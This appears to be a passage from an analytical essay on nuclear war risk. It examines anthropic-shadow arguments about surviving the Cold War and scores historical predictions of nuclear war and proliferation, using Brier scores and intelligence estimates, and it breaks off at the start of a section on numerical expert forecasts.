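Galef's near misses each looked plausible, but it was hard to believe that all of them had happened without a war. In *nuclear war anthropics*, a forum discussion of that interview, one participant suggested an explanation that neither Galef nor Ord had mentioned. Each estimate of 25% could be about right if few people survive to count near misses in the histories where a crisis led to war. Almost everyone who looked back would then find a surprisingly long run of good outcomes. If this is correct, eighty-one years without nuclear use are much weaker evidence than the earlier calculations suggest.

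### The argument and its sources

In its strictest form, the argument about the Cold War has four steps:

1. A nuclear war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back on it.
2. Anyone who looks back will therefore find no such war, whether the danger was small or enormous.
3. An observation that was certain either way cannot favour one view over the other.
4. The absence of such a war is therefore no evidence that the danger was small.

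The reasoning comes from work on cosmic disasters. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They argued that the survival of life on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not rule out even a disaster every 10,000 years in a typical region of space, because observers can exist only where no such disaster has yet happened. To avoid this bias, they used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such disasters were frequent, almost all civilisations would have arisen on planets that formed earlier than Earth. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that the rate is below one per billion years, but warned that this limit does not cover disasters that depend on technology,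 such as nuclear annihilation.

In *Anthropic shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) gave the problem its name, which refers to the set of past catastrophes that nobody could observe because they would have left no observers. They argued that people who rely on historical frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of such catastrophes. For events certain to extinguish humanity, they recommended "no confidence in historically based probability estimates", according to a passage quoted in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024).

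Other writers applied the idea to the Cold War. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) illustrates it with a demon that kills everyone if a coin lands tails, so that survivors only see heads. *Anthropics doesn’t explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* describes a Facebook thread in which someone asked why there had been no nuclear war. The most popular answer was that people are more likely to find themselves in a world without one.

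### What was certain and what was not

Surviving the Cold War is evidence that it was less dangerous, because survival was more likely if the danger was small. Armstrong, in *Anthropics made easy?*, asked seven people whether it was evidence, and five got it wrong. The mistake is to treat survival as certain because anyone looking back must have survived, when a war could have left no one to look back.

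A dialogue in *the anthropic principle five short examples* applies the mistaken reasoning to an extreme case. One character hands another a heavy metal ball and says it is enriched uranium, enough that it should explode within a microsecond. By the argument above, the fact that they are both still alive is no evidence that the ball is something else, which nobody would accept.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses a game of Russian roulette to argue that survivors can learn from having survived. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in a thousand and the other once in a thousand. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and has to play again. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in a thousand. The choice would make no difference if surviving the first round had taught the player nothing.

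### Thomas's supervolcano

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest reply to the anthropic shadow, using an imaginary case called Supervolcano. Before each generation, an enormous eruption has a chance P of occurring, and each eruption has a chance Q of leaving life intact. (*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) contains an earlier version of this model, with a single catastrophe.) Jack, who lives in a late generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He can count past eruptions in the geological record, none of which was fatal.

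Ćirković and colleagues used a P of 50% and a Q of 10%. Each generation then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives and a 45% chance of extinction. If life has survived, the chance that a given generation had an eruption is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

Survivors would therefore expect to find eruptions in about one in eleven generations, although the true chance is one in two, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the actual probability is 5.5 times the estimate from the record.

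Thomas accepts the arithmetic but denies that Jack should multiply his estimate by 5.5. The calculation starts from a known P and predicts what survivors will find, whereas Jack has to infer P from what he finds, including the fact that life has lasted until his generation. Thomas argues that long survival is evidence that P is low, while the frequency of past eruptions, given survival, is evidence that P is higher than that frequency. He claims that these two effects cancel, so with a long enough record Jack should believe that P is close to the frequency he sees.

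To see them cancel, suppose Jack finds one eruption in eleven generations, Q is 10%, and he compares a P of 1/11 with a P of 1/2.

| Evidence | Chance if P is 1/11 | Chance if P is 1/2 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived eleven generations | 39% | 0.14% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.054% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

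If the eruptions had been harmless, a record of one eruption in eleven generations would also have favoured a rate of 1/11 by 72 to 1. Their deadliness makes no difference because, once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on Q. Someone who looks only at the second row will think the danger is much greater than the record indicates. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect, because that person ignores how improbable the high rate already was.

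If every eruption is fatal, Jack is bound to find none. Thomas compares this to a coin landing tails a thousand times in a row, which should make anyone confident that the chance of heads is close to zero. On this view, eighty-one years without a war that killed everyone are the same kind of evidence as any other eighty-one years without an event, and the same zero-event bound applies.

### Fish, centenarians and a Martian

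Much of the anthropic shadow's appeal comes from familiar cases of biased samples. In the first case Thomas discusses, Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't infer from her catch whether the pond has smaller fish. In the second, David finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, and none has had a fatal heart attack. That is no evidence that the diet is good for the heart, because David chose people who were still alive. Thinking otherwise would be survivorship bias, the error of treating survivors as typical of everyone who faced the same risk.

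Thomas argues that these cases mislead because how each sample arose is unrelated to the question. The size of the holes in Sarah's net doesn't depend on what lives in the pond. If an expert had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes would be good evidence that there were no small fish. If David had chosen ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence about their diet. Jack's existence does depend on the eruption rate, so his case is closer to these altered versions.

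Thomas adds Jill to test whether it matters that Jack could not have seen a fatal eruption. Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and she studies Earth's history until she knows everything Jack knows about it. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, so nobody would say that the shadow affects her estimate. The only relevant difference between them is that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should affect an estimate of volcanic risk.

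A participant in *nuclear war anthropics* takes the opposite view, comparing a shopkeeper whose family has always lived in Washington with a New Zealander. If there had been a nuclear war, the shopkeeper would probably not exist, whereas the New Zealander probably would. The participant concludes that the absence of war gives the shopkeeper weaker evidence that the danger is low. But it would be strange if the two had to estimate the danger differently after studying the same history books together.

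### What the rules for observers imply

Thomas assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances even when the outcome affects how many people exist, and acknowledges that this is controversial. Philosophers who study such cases mostly use one of two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers who actually exist in a chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers who might have existed, so a possible world with twice as many people gets twice the weight.

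Suppose there is one inhabited world, equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It goes through a period of nuclear crises, which it has a 90% chance of surviving if it is safe and a 10% chance if it is dangerous. If it doesn't survive, everyone dies. One billion people live before the crises and, if the world survives, another billion live afterwards.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
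| Belief in the safe world before knowing when one lives | 50% | 63% |
| Weight on living after the crises in a safe world | 0.45 × 1/2 = 0.225 | 0.45 × 1 = 0.45 |
| Weight on living after the crises in a dangerous world | 0.05 × 1/2 = 0.025 | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| Belief in the safe world after learning that it survived | 90% | 90% |

The chance that the world is safe and survives is 0.45, and the chance that it is dangerous and survives is 0.05. Self-sampling multiplies each chance by the share of that world's people who live after the crises, which is one half. Self-indication multiplies each by the number of those people, which is one billion. Both rules therefore favour the safe world by nine to one, as would an ordinary calculation that ignored observers. Under self-indication, safety is already more probable before survival is taken into account, because safe worlds tend to have more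 people, so survival raises that probability by less.

*Against Anthropic Shadow* shows that the shadow does return, but only if there are many inhabited planets and the reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history. Suppose there are a thousand worlds like the one above, either all safe or all dangerous. About 900 survive if they are safe, and about 100 if they are dangerous. If people count themselves only among those living after the crises, they were certain to find themselves there in either case, so the probability they assign to safety stays at 50%. If they also include everyone who lived before the crises, it rises to 84%, and under self-indication it rises to 90%. The shadow therefore depends on leaving out everyone who lived before the crises, which is hard to justify. It is also unclear what "the same point in history" would mean on another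 planet.

### Turchin's defence

Alexey Turchin's *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022) is the most determined defence of anthropic shadows. It accepts that the self-indication assumption rules out extreme shadows, but argues that weaker ones remain because some dangers may exist on every planet that can produce intelligent life. Asteroids, for example, may have brought Earth its water and cleared the way for mammals, so there may be no observers on worlds without asteroids.

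Dangerous worlds may also be so common that most observers live on dangerous worlds that happened to survive. Turchin imagines 10,000 planets that each have a 1% chance of survival and ten that are sure to survive. About a hundred of the dangerous planets survive, so an observer is ten times as likely to be on a dangerous planet as on a safe one. This is correct, but survival is still strong evidence of safety, because it reduces the ratio of dangerous to safe planets from a thousand to one to ten to one. The observer should still expect danger because dangerous planets were so much more common at the start.

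Turchin's more original argument is about who counts as an observer. He limits the reference class to people who can understand the anthropic shadow, and dates the first substantial numbers of them to the late twentieth century. This excludes the early humans who lived through thousands of years of natural hazards, which makes the shadow stronger for natural disasters. Turchin concedes that the argument fails for nuclear war. Physicists have discussed anthropic reasoning since the 1970s, so if nuclear war typically came within about ten years, few people who think about the subject would be living this late.

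He then argues that a typical wait of 1,000 years is also unlikely, because people would be living surprisingly early in it, and settles on about 100 years. Here he treats the present as a random moment in the nuclear age, the same assumption that caused the trouble with Gott's rule.

Turchin's title refers to another possible effect, anthropic fragility. An overinflated balloon may last a long time and still burst at the touch of a pin. Similarly, if luck has preserved a fragile system, its long survival may lead people to underestimate how easily it could be destroyed. Turchin thinks people could make this mistake about how easily a nuclear war could be provoked. A long quiet period is poor evidence about a kind of shock that has not yet happened, which is a reason to examine warning systems and procedures directly, whatever one thinks about missing observers.

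### Most nuclear wars would leave people to remember them

The discussion so far has considered only a war with no survivors, the case in which the anthropic shadow is strongest. But the past eighty years have also been free of isolated nuclear strikes, which would leave nearly everyone alive to look back on them, as people do on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Even someone who rejects the rest of Thomas's argument can use his formula to see how small the effect then is. Suppose the chance of use is 1% a year and one use in a hundred would end humanity, so Q is 99%. Survivors would expect to find uses in 0.99% of years instead of 1%. Correcting for the shadow would raise an estimate of 1% to about 1.01%, a far smaller change than switching from Laplace's prior to Jeffreys's would make.

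A war can also kill some observers but not all. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* notes that people then see too many peaceful outcomes, but only in proportion to the population difference between worlds with and without a war. In *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a philosophy student calculates this effect for an all-out war that reduces the population by 95%. If half of all worlds had such a war, about 95% of the people alive in the 2020s would still live in worlds that had not. The essay assumes that many worlds exist and that a large share of them have faced the same danger.

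The next table applies the same method to wars of different sizes. Without any selection effect, the record favours an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 4% by 25 to 1. The right-hand column counts only people alive today, which is the reference class that makes the selection effect strongest.

| Effect of a war on today's population | How strongly the record favours 0.1% a year over 4% |
|---|---|
| 240,000 fewer people, as many as died in Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 25 to 1 |
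| 10 million fewer people | 25 to 1 |
| Half as many people | 14 to 1 |
| 95% fewer people | 2.3 to 1 |
| Nobody left | 1 to 1 |

The selection effect is too small to notice for a single nuclear strike, or even for a war that killed 10 million people. It matters only when a war kills most of the people who could have looked back.

Counting only people who study such questions would enlarge the effect, since a nuclear war would probably destroy many universities. A participant in *nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in the subject, in which case the record would favour the lower risk by only 3.6 to 1. But *Anthropics doesn't explain why the Cold War stayed Cold* shows that if the reference class can be narrowed to people who already know a fact, the same reasoning can explain away any fact. For example, people could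 not know that King George VI had five siblings if he had had six, but nobody thinks this explains the size of his family.

The anthropic shadow could still matter for the chance of an all-out war or of extinction, if one accepts a narrow reference class. Even then, smaller wars limit how much danger it could hide, because they leave survivors. Suppose the chance of nuclear use had been 4% a year and half of all uses would have killed everyone. About 81% of the histories that avoided extinction would then contain at least one smaller nuclear war since 1945, and ours contains none. For most surviving histories to be as quiet as ours at that rate, at least about four in five uses would have to end in extinction, and those would have to include strikes on countries that had no nuclear weapons to fire back.

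## Cold War predictions of war and proliferation, scored

If survivors can learn from having survived, they can also check earlier predictions against what happened. Several famous writers of the Cold War thought nuclear war was certain, or certain unless governments changed course, and many officials expected the bomb to spread to far more countries than it did. UnHerd (2021) revisited one of these predictions, by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, partly to mock intellectuals. How much a failed prediction should count against the person who made it depends on exactly what they predicted.

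### Turning words into scores

To score a prediction, we need to know the event, its probability, the deadline and any conditions. If forecasters give the probability in words rather than numbers, readers have to guess the number, and their guesses differ. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who soon afterwards took charge of the office that wrote such estimates, asked colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

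The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The table gives the scores for a forecast of war when no war comes by the deadline. The last column compares the forecaster with a rival who was certain of peace, assuming we trusted the two equally at the start.

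| Stated chance of war | Brier score | Trust in the forecaster afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 44% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 49.7% |

Peace refutes a person who said that war was certain. It barely touches one who said 20%, because that person expected peace too.

A prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong, though it becomes less believable with each decade in which the predicted event doesn't happen. Conditional predictions are even harder to score. If someone predicts war unless governments change course, peace counts against the prediction only if governments didn't change course, and people rarely agree on whether they did.

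### Predictions that war was certain

| Who and when | What would happen | Deadline | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attlee, 1945 | The loss of civilisation | None | Unless the powers took a "bold course" | They did not, and civilisation survives |
| Russell, 1945 | "We shall all perish" | None | Unless people acquired some common sense | Too vague to score |
| Russell, 1950 | Extinction, barbarism or world government | 2000 | Unless something unforeseeable occurred | None of the three |
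| Snow, 1960 | Nuclear bombs "going off" | 1970 | Unless the powers agreed to limit nuclear arms | A partial test ban in 1963, and no use |
| Russell, 1967 | The end of the human race | None | If the great powers kept to their policies | They kept some and changed others |
| Morgenthau, 1979 | A third world war, fought with nuclear weapons | "Long" | None | No such war in 47 years |

The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made the boldest prediction. In December 1960 he told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that accepting limits on nuclear arms, starting with an end to tests, carried a risk. Without limits, he said, it was "not a risk but a certainty" that China and several other states would have a stock of bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten.

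The earlier steps in Snow's prediction were fairly accurate. China tested a bomb in 1964, France already had one, and the arms race did speed up. Only the last step, from more bombs to their use, failed completely. Snow could have pointed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but it was a much smaller change than the one he had called for. It left the powers free to test underground and to build as many weapons as they liked, and China and France never signed it. It seems fair to count the prediction as a failure, and a bad one, since he had called it a certainty.

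Russell's 1950 prediction had a longer deadline and a broader escape clause. He wrote that, unless something unforeseeable occurred, the century would end with humanity extinct, reduced to barbarism or under a single government. Instead, several hostile states kept their nuclear weapons for decades without using them. In *Future of Socialism* (1947), George Orwell had already listed, among other possibilities, that the weapons would inspire so much fear "that everyone will refrain from using them". Someone who read widely in 1950 could have known of this fourth outcome, so the escape clause doesn't excuse Russell's error.

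Attlee's case is less clear. On 28 August 1945, as Britain's new prime minister, he wrote in a memorandum for his Cabinet that "only a bold course can save civilisation", according to The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*. He meant that governments should give up war altogether. They did not, and Attlee himself authorised a British bomb in January 1947. His condition for disaster was therefore met. The disaster has not come, but he set no date for it.

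Yet Michael Quinlan, who had been the top civil servant at the Ministry of Defence, praises the same memorandum for its clarity in *Introduction*, a preface to a collection of British Cabinet papers on the bomb. He singles out Attlee's remarks that the modern conception of war was "completely out of date" and that the bomb had made it "essential to end wars". Both judgements of the memorandum can be right, because Attlee saw within three weeks that a war between nuclear-armed powers would make no sense, but wrongly supposed that they would fight one anyway unless they abolished war.

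In an article he was still writing when he heard about Nagasaki, Bertrand Russell wrote that humanity would either perish or have to acquire "some slight degree of common sense". Nobody can score this prediction, because any year without a war could count as evidence of common sense.

In 1967 Russell wrote in his last manuscript, *The Last Essay*, that the end of the human race was "inevitable" if the great powers continued their present policies. He had the Cuban crisis in mind. He thought Khrushchev's nerve had failed at the last moment and could not be relied on to fail again. But a few paragraphs later he wrote that ten more years of peace would make it "possible to hope", so he seems not to have meant "inevitable" as a probability of 100%. The great powers got through those ten years without a war between them, so by his own test there was some hope by 1977.

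Russell also thought it practically certain that the next serious war would exterminate humanity. If he meant a war between the great powers, the claim remains untested, because none has taken place since.

Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the realist school of international relations, predicted war unconditionally. In 1979 he said that the world was "moving ineluctably towards a third world war", that nothing could prevent it, and that the international system was too unstable to survive for long. His former student Francis Boyle published the remark in 1985. Morgenthau named no date, so the score depends on what he meant by "long". If he meant even odds of war within ten years, the chance of 47 years without one was about 4%, and if he meant even odds within twenty years, it was about 20%. The absence of war is strong evidence against his prediction on the first reading, but only moderate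 evidence against it on the second.

Other warnings from those years were claims about how great the danger was, not predictions of war. Humphry (1982) collects several. Lord Mountbatten, a former chief of the British defence staff, said that the world stood "on the brink of the final abyss". Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, thought the world was more perilous than ever, and the American diplomat George Kennan compared the nuclear powers to lemmings heading for the sea. These claims may have been wrong, but the absence of war since then is weak evidence against them, because even a high risk of war does not make war certain.

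### People who expected the bomb to keep the peace

A list of failed predictions of disaster is a biased sample, because people remember dramatic predictions and rarely repeat correct ones. Some early writers expected non-use, or at least saw how it could happen.

The economist Jacob Viner argued in 1945 that the threat of retaliation would make the bomb a force for peace. The strategist Bernard Brodie developed the idea a year later, writing that the chief purpose of the American military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". The New York Review of Books calls this the classic formulation.

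Neither of them gave a probability, and Brodie was writing more about what armed forces should do than about what would happen. They deserve credit for identifying an outcome that Russell later left out, but non-use alone does not show that they were right about its cause. Orwell's essay is a reason for caution, because he was right that fear might prevent nuclear war but called that the worst possibility of all. He thought it would freeze the world into two or three slave states that nobody could overthrow, but the Soviet Union dissolved 44 years later.

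In the early 1980s, another essay in The New York Review of Books attributed almost four decades of non-use to the interests of the nuclear powers. It said that this condition would or would not continue, which is sensible but can't be scored because it makes no prediction.

We also have little more reason to trust very confident optimists than less confident ones. A person who gave peace a 95% chance of lasting until 2000 and one who gave it 80% both expected what happened. If we trusted them equally in 1950, we should now trust the first only slightly more, by 54% to 46%.

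### The first Soviet bomb

Forecasts about the spread of the bomb are easier to check because they cover many countries and several deadlines. The earliest forecasts concerned a single country and erred in the opposite direction from later ones.

Few people with inside knowledge thought the American nuclear monopoly would last. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared on 15 November 1945 that "no single nation can in fact have a monopoly" of the new weapons. *Cablegram from Addison to Chifley* (Addison, 1945) relayed their statement to the Australian prime minister. British scientists assumed that both halves of the world would own large numbers of bombs within fifteen years, according to a 1954 account in The Spectator. Both forecasts came true, although we know of the second only from that later account.

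People got the date of the first Soviet bomb test wrong. The test took place on 29 August 1949, and Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects the American forecasts of it.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years too late |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 | 2 years too late |
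| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | 1947 | Nearly 2 years too early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years too late |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | 1952 | About 3 years too late |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | Nearly 4 years too late |

Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was at least four years away and might not come before 1970. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the same year that the Soviet Union would not have the bomb for a long time. In 1954, at the hearings on his security clearance, he admitted this had been "a bad guess".

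Groves knew more secrets than anyone else, but his forecast was the least accurate. One secret was that his organisation controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, but uranium proved fairly common once people looked for it. Groves also judged, correctly, that the ruined Soviet economy could not spare the effort to build a bomb under normal conditions. But Gordin points out that conditions under Stalin were not normal. Stalin could force the whole economy to serve the project, strip Eastern Europe of its industrial plant and draw on spies inside the American programme.

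The physicists' predictions were closer, though partly by luck. They thought the physics was the hard part and knew their Soviet colleagues could do it, but the delays came from the shortages of uranium and industrial capacity that Groves had expected.

The forecasts also didn't define having a bomb, which could mean having a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile with aircraft to deliver it. People could therefore say "five years" in 1945 and again in 1947 and 1949 without noticing that the predicted date kept getting later. Gordin sees the same vagueness in today's forecasts of artificial general intelligence.

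British military chiefs predicted Soviet progress rather better and British progress much worse. In December 1945 they expected the Soviet Union to be able to make 50 bombs a year by 1953, which implied a first bomb well before then. They expected Britain and Canada together to reach 60 a year by 1950, but Britain did not test its first bomb until 1952.

### How many countries would follow

The British chiefs also counted 17 nations with the potential to build atomic weapons, mainly because they had the raw material at home or in their colonies. Many more such lists appeared in the late 1950s, when only the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb and American officials spoke of the "fourth country problem".

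US intelligence agencies wrote their first joint estimate of nuclear proliferation in June 1957. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) describes that estimate and its successors. The analysts thought that up to ten countries could produce nuclear weapons on a limited scale, and they were nearly certain that "an increasing number of countries" would have them within a decade. They considered Sweden likely to build a bomb and gave Japan an even chance of doing so.

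The estimate's central claim came true, despite its reputation for gloom. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel had begun to build an arsenal by 1967. But the claim was vague enough that a single new country would have satisfied it. The analysts did worse on particular countries. They were wrong about Japan and Sweden, and did not know that France had already made the basic decisions.

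Later estimates were more careful. In 1961 the analysts listed Sweden, Israel, West Germany, India and Japan as likely candidates, along with France, which had already tested. Of the first five, Israel and India eventually built weapons. In June 1963 the analysts correctly predicted that there would be no widespread proliferation over the next ten years.

President Kennedy was more pessimistic than his own intelligence agencies. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In a later answer he raised the figure to as many as 25 (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). A secret Defense Department memorandum that reached the White House in February 1963 listed eight more countries that would probably be able to produce nuclear weapons within ten years: Canada, China, India,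 Israel, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. Even if all eight had built them, there would have been twelve nuclear powers.

| Year | Kennedy's fear | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | – | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7, counting India after its test of 1974 |
| 2026 | – | 9 |

Of the eight countries in the memorandum, China and Israel had weapons by 1973, and India tested a device in 1974. Kennedy feared six new nuclear powers by 1970 and at least eleven by 1975. There were two by 1970 and three by 1975. But he said only that there "may be" so many. If he meant a 20% chance, the outcome counts little against his forecast, but if he meant that it was likely, he was badly wrong.

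### The estimate of October 1964

The estimate that the agencies finished five days after China's first test is the best one to score, because the analysts gave rough odds for each country. The Wilson Center's *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India’s Bomb But Not Israel’s* lists these odds. Scoring them requires turning the analysts' words into numbers, and the numbers below are only one reasonable reading.

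| Judgement in October 1964 | Chance it implies | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| India will decide to build weapons within a few years: "better than even" | 60% | No decision for years | 0.36 |
| Sweden will build weapons: "less than even" | 40% | It did not | 0.16 |
| Japan will decide to build weapons: "odds against" | 30% | It did not | 0.09 |
| West Germany will build weapons: unlikely | 20% | It did not | 0.04 |
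| Israel has decided to build weapons: "probably" not yet | 30% | It had | 0.49 |

The average is 0.23, barely better than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to everything. It depends a good deal on India, though, because readers can disagree about whether that forecast came true. India tested a device in 1974, and the Wilson Center's title credits the analysts with predicting India's bomb. If we count that forecast as correct, the average improves to 0.19.

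The serious error in the 1964 estimate was about Israel. The analysts thought that Israel lacked a plant to separate plutonium from reactor fuel, and that it would need two years to build one and two more to make a weapon for its bombers. On that timetable it could not have a bomb before late 1968. According to the historian Avner Cohen, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion had made the basic decisions in 1962, and Israel had two bombs in June 1967. The same agencies had been much more accurate on this point in 1963, with a year's less information. As Burr (2012) notes, they had then expected Israel to try to produce a weapon within several years unless outside pressure stopped it.

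The analysts also made some accurate predictions. After China's test, they saw India as a serious candidate to build nuclear weapons, and thought that if it did, Pakistan would probably follow with Chinese help. Pakistan did so, although it held its first tests only in 1998. A report from the mid-1970s named Iran, Libya, Taiwan and South Africa as states that might acquire weapons. Of these, only South Africa built them.

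*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) finds that, across the whole period, nuclear weapons spread more slowly than most experts had forecast. Independent experts were further off than the intelligence agencies, so the agencies' reputation for raising false alarms is somewhat unfair, at least for 1963 and 1964.

### Why forecasters expected too many nuclear states

Forecasters' most common mistake was to predict proliferation from a country's technical capability. Analysts can count reactors and engineers, but they have to guess what a government wants. *The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) shows that capability has been a poor predictor. By the most pessimistic count, 39 states had at some time engaged in nuclear activities that might lead to a weapon, but only ten, about one in four, ever built one. Sweden and Switzerland did military nuclear work and stopped. More states gave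 up such work after acquiring a research reactor than before, the opposite of what we would expect if capability led to weapons.

Relying on capability also explains the errors about the Soviet Union. Groves underestimated the Soviet government because its economy was poor and devastated, but it was determined to get the bomb whatever the sacrifice. China, Pakistan and North Korea were also poor when they built their weapons. Analysts in 1957 overestimated the chance that Japan would build the bomb because it was rich and skilled, though its government did not want one. Forecasters who rely on capability will expect determined countries to take longer than they do, and will too often predict that reluctant countries will build the bomb.

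Pelopidas blames a deeper belief that the number of nuclear states must keep rising. He traces it partly to the word "proliferation", which the strategist Albert Wohlstetter applied to nuclear weapons in 1961. Biologists used the word for cells that multiply by dividing, so it suggests that weapons spread by themselves, with each new nuclear state setting off others. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Future That Never Came* says that the spread of the bomb to many other countries once seemed "a foregone conclusion".

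Egypt is Pelopidas's best case against the idea that proliferation is a chain reaction. It started a military nuclear programme in the 1950s, when Israel's programme was little known and Egypt's conventional forces were stronger. By the early 1970s it had lost a war to Israel and knew much more about the Israeli bomb. It then gave up its own nuclear ambitions.

Officials and experts also held on to the belief despite evidence against it. South Africa announced in March 1993 that it had dismantled its six bombs, and American intelligence officials remained suspicious long after international inspectors had finished. When no such weapons turned up in Iraq in 2003, some experts suggested that Iraq had moved them to Syria. Pelopidas argues that experts remember the states that surprised them by building a bomb and forget the larger number that surprised them by not building one.

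This is persuasive about much public debate, but it fits the intelligence record less well. The analysts who wrote in 1963 that there would be no widespread proliferation did not think it was unstoppable. They probably erred on the side of alarm over individual countries because officials forgive a false alarm more readily than a failure to foresee a bomb.

### Predictions that defeat themselves

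A third explanation is more flattering to the forecasters. Governments heard the warnings and acted, so the warnings failed because they worked.

There is good evidence that governments did act. Kennedy described his fear of 15 or 20 nuclear powers while arguing for a test ban, and the treaty followed in August. After China's test, President Johnson set up a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defence secretary, which warned in January 1965 that the world was close to a point of no return. According to Gard, the committee's report laid the basis for American leadership in negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968. The United States also offered West Germany access to American nuclear weapons in wartime so that it would not build its own.

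If warnings change policy, the bare score is unfair to them. Suppose that a country has an 80% chance of building a bomb if nobody intervenes and a 20% chance if the great powers put pressure on it, and that a warning has a 75% chance of producing that pressure. The chance that the country builds a bomb after the warning is

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%

A forecast of "80% unless we act" would be perfectly accurate even if the bad outcome happened only about a third of the time. A forecast of simply "80%" would be wrong, because without a condition it should allow for what governments will do in response. Kennedy's forecast was somewhere between the two, since he stated no condition but was asking for a treaty.

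Anyone whose prediction fails can use this defence, so it needs evidence that the warning led to the policy and that the policy made the difference. For the spread of weapons, the first is fairly well established and the second only partly. The agencies predicted in June 1963, five years before the treaty, that proliferation would be limited, so they must have thought that other restraints were already strong. Public opposition helped to stop Sweden from building a bomb. Most states without a nuclear ally never tried to build one, while Britain and France built theirs despite American protection. Yusuf adds that American policy sometimes went against the intelligence forecasts.

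The defence is even weaker for predictions of war. Snow may have helped the case for a test ban, but nobody has shown that the ban prevented a nuclear war. Russell campaigned against the bomb for years, and in 1967 he judged that he had achieved "something perhaps, but sadly little".

### How far to discount today's warnings

Attlee, Russell, Snow and Morgenthau were all wrong about the same thing, so their failed predictions are one piece of evidence about the danger, namely the record of non-use. If the Cuban crisis had ended in an all-out nuclear war, Attlee's prediction, Russell's 1950 prediction and Snow's would all have come true together. Adding more failed predictions to the list does not strengthen that evidence, and counting them does not show that such warnings are nearly always false. At a steady risk of 1% a year, there was a 44% chance that every prediction of nuclear use since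 1945 would fail.

The failed predictions discredit the kind of argument Attlee and Russell made, that the world had to choose between abolishing war and destroying itself. Both men overlooked a third possibility, that hostile states would keep the weapons and threaten each other without starting a nuclear war. Anyone who now claims the nuclear age can end in only two ways should explain why this situation can't continue. A warning that the annual risk is 1%, or even 3%, doesn't depend on that claim, and Snow's mistake is no reason to dismiss it.

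Warnings about proliferation should be discounted more heavily than warnings of war, because forecasters were wrong about many countries separately. The experts Pelopidas criticised in 2011 named Japan, Egypt and Turkey as states that might soon follow North Korea and Iran, and then Indonesia, Australia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. Fifteen years later, none of the seven has a nuclear weapon. Together with the eight countries in the 1963 memorandum, that makes three correct forecasts out of fifteen, counting Japan twice.

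One in five is a reasonable starting point for the next such list if past restraints still hold. It is much too low for a government that has already decided to build a bomb. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test was probably almost five years away, but it came eleven months later.

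## Numerical forecasts by experts and forecasters

Verbal warnings are hard to score, so researchers have increasingly asked for numerical forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has contributed to much of this work since 1988. Respondents include specialists in nuclear policy or national security, and superforecasters, who beat specialists and intelligence analysts in large forecasting tournaments. Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions that resolved within six months, whereas the nuclear surveys usually cover decades.

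### The forecasts on one scale

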